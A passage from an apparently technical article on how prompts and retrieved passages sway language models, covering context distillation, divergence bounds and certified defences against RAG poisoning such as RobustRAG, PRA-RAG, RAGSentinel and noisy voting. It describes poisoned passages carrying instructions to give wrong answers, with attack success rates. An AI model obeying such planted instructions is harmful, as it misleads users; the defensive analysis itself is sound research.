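Removing one influence can also strengthen another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay as calm after its answers were rejected 20 times as it was at the start. Before training, 62.4% of its final replies to chat requests showed high distress, and afterwards none did. But the model became easier to push into a harmful persona when biographical facts about figures such as Hitler followed a question. Its average safety score in that case fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the same facts came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5. Testing only one order would have given a misleading picture of the side effects.

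### Moving a prompt into the weights

If a prompt has a good effect, developers may want to bring the output without the prompt closer to the output with it. *Context distillation* does this by training a "student" that never sees the prompt to imitate a "teacher" that does. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trace the method to papers from 2021 and 2022. The usual version trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote. In theirs, the student writes an answer without the prompt, and training then compares the two models' predictions at each token of that answer:

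loss = average over tokens of KL(student without prompt, teacher with prompt)

The student therefore practices recovering from its own mistakes. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of a set of medical questions correctly with no prompt and 66.4% with a prompt optimized for such questions. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the new version.

The student beat the teacher it was imitating, which is odd because the loss contains no correct answers. For a related task, Ye and colleagues suggest that the additional training questions helped. Some of the 16.9-point improvement over the original model may therefore come from training on medical questions rather than from the prompt. Training another student on the same questions with an unprompted teacher would help separate the two effects.

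*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) applies context distillation to documents, so that the model behaves as if a document were still in its context. This removes the risk of a failed search but makes the facts harder to correct. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead learns one special token that has the effect of a long prompt. This saves space in the context, but the model still depends on an input and loses the behaviour if the token is missing.

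### What a small divergence guarantees

A small divergence limits how much any behaviour can change. For any event, such as a refusal, Pinsker's inequality states that:

difference in the event's probability ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a difference of at most √0.01 = 0.1, which is how much the probability of "yes" differed in the yes-or-no example.

Training minimizes the average divergence, which can be small even when the output for one request changes a lot. Suppose a model always refuses a certain dangerous request with its system prompt but refuses it only 13.5% of the time without the prompt. The divergence between its outputs with and without the prompt is ln(1/0.135) = 2 nats for this request. If the model behaves identically with and without the prompt on 99 other requests, the average over all 100 is only 0.02 nats, even though removing the prompt lowers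 the refusal rate on the dangerous request by 86 percentage points. The average also provides no guarantee for requests that were not in the training set.

Long answers cause another problem, because the divergences of individual tokens add up. A 100-token answer with a divergence of 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in probability to √(2/2) = 1, which it can never exceed anyway. A developer can still use these averages to compare two training methods, but they are poor evidence that an input can never change a model's behaviour much.

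### Mixing two predictions

A system can guarantee a limit for every request by mixing two versions of its output, one produced with the optional input and one without:

mixture = w × (output with the input) + (1 − w) × (output without it)

The simplest way to limit an input's effect is to make one random choice per request, running the model with the input with probability w and without it otherwise. The input then can't change the probability of any event in the output by more than w, however strange or malicious it is. Choosing separately at each token gives a much weaker limit, because small chances accumulate. With w = 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten tokens comes from the model with the input is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

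Limiting how much an input can change the output also limits how much it can help. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly from memory and 90% with documents. If the mixture gives the output with documents a weight of w = 0.1, it scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%. Its removal loss falls from 50 points to 5, but it also loses nine-tenths of the benefit of retrieval.

### Voting on separate answers

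Retrieval systems can preserve more of the benefit because they usually fetch several documents, and an attacker may control only a few. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which answers the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

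For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. Suppose that seven of ten passages lead to answer A, two lead to B and one gives no answer. Replacing a passage can take a vote from A and give one to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After two such replacements, A still wins by 5 to 4. After three, B wins by 5 to 4. So A survives any two replacements but not every set of three. (If the attacker happened to replace the two B passages and the one with no answer, A would win by 7 to 3.)

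Free-text answers are harder to tally, since "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, keep those that appear often enough, and ask the model to answer again from the keywords alone. Alternatively, it can add up the probabilities the separate runs give each possible next token. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

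Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword method on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, with ten passages per question and Llama 2 7B as the model. Ordinary retrieval gave 61% correct answers, and the keyword method gave 64%. When a malicious passage contained instructions to give a wrong answer, ordinary retrieval fell to 1%, while the keyword method stayed at 64%. For 34% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would remain correct whatever a single inserted passage contained. The proof doesn't cover the other 30% that the method answered correctly, though an attack might still fail on those questions.

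Separate reading also has drawbacks. In tests with another model, Mistral 7B, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval. More importantly, no separate answer can combine facts from two passages. Reading passages in groups helps, but it leaves fewer votes, which weakens the guarantee. With groups of three, one version of RobustRAG recovered the 7 points of accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA, but it could prove fewer answers safe.

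### Newer defences

Two later systems avoid generating a separate answer from every passage. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, convert groups of passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system looks for a group whose embedding lies close to more than half of the others, then gives the model a weighted average of that group's passage embeddings. These are results on Natural Questions, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned in the attack:

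| Model | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| Vicuna 7B | RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

PRA-RAG was best at blocking the attacker's answer, and it took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. But both defences made Vicuna much less accurate when there was no attack, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

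PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than these results suggest. It limits how far poisoned passages can move the combined embedding, but a small movement might still change the answer. The limits are also loose. Their averages range from 48 to 134 degrees across the attacks, models and datasets, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero. Finally, the guarantee requires most groups to be free of poison. Eight passages form 56 groups of three, of which 35 are clean if one passage is poisoned. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, which is less than half.

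*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters out suspicious documents before the model answers. A separate open model reads the question with each document, and the system measures how the document changes that model's internal state. It removes documents whose effect differs too much from that of the majority. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned document if most documents are clean and the poisoned ones have clearly different effects on the internal state. The proof depends heavily on the second condition, which they acknowledge some false documents may not meet. The filter also keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, so it can discard useful ones. Like any majority rule, it may discard the only correct document if the others repeat a common mistake.

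### Adding noise to the vote

A vote with a fixed rule protects an answer with a large lead but does little when the lead is small, because a single passage can then decide the result. *Differential privacy*, which researchers developed to protect individual records in a database, sets a limit that holds in both cases. When it is applied to retrieved passages, replacing any one passage can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stricter limit. An answer with a probability of 50% could rise to at most 55% with ε = 0.1 and at most 82% with ε = 1.

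A system can meet this requirement by adding random noise to each vote count before it picks the winner. For a vote between two fixed options, noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2/ε is enough. In the 7-to-2 vote above, this noise would make B win about 9% of the time with ε = 1 and 44% of the time with the stricter ε = 0.1, even though the passages clearly favour A. A lead of 50 votes could withstand the same noise much better, but a search may not find enough relevant passages to produce one.

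### Dependence on retrieval as a whole

Limiting the influence of each passage doesn't limit how much a system depends on having passages at all. Without retrieval, Llama 2 answered only 2% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly. The removal loss was therefore 59 points for the ordinary system and 62 points for RobustRAG. The defence made the system far less vulnerable to one bad passage and slightly more dependent on retrieval. (This isn't a baseline shortfall. The questions concern recent news, and the model simply didn't know the answers.)

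Differential privacy has the same limitation. Replacing ten passages can multiply a probability by up to e^(10ε), so even with ε = 0.1, an answer's probability could rise from 50% to 82%. With ε = 1, it could rise to almost 100%.

Mixing limits the total effect of retrieval, but here it would remove most of the benefit. With a weight of 0.1 on ordinary retrieval, Llama 2 would score 0.1 × 61 + 0.9 × 2, or about 8%. Limiting the total effect makes sense only if the model can do most of the task without the input, as the puzzle solver could after training with its description sometimes missing. For questions about recent news, limiting each passage's influence is better.
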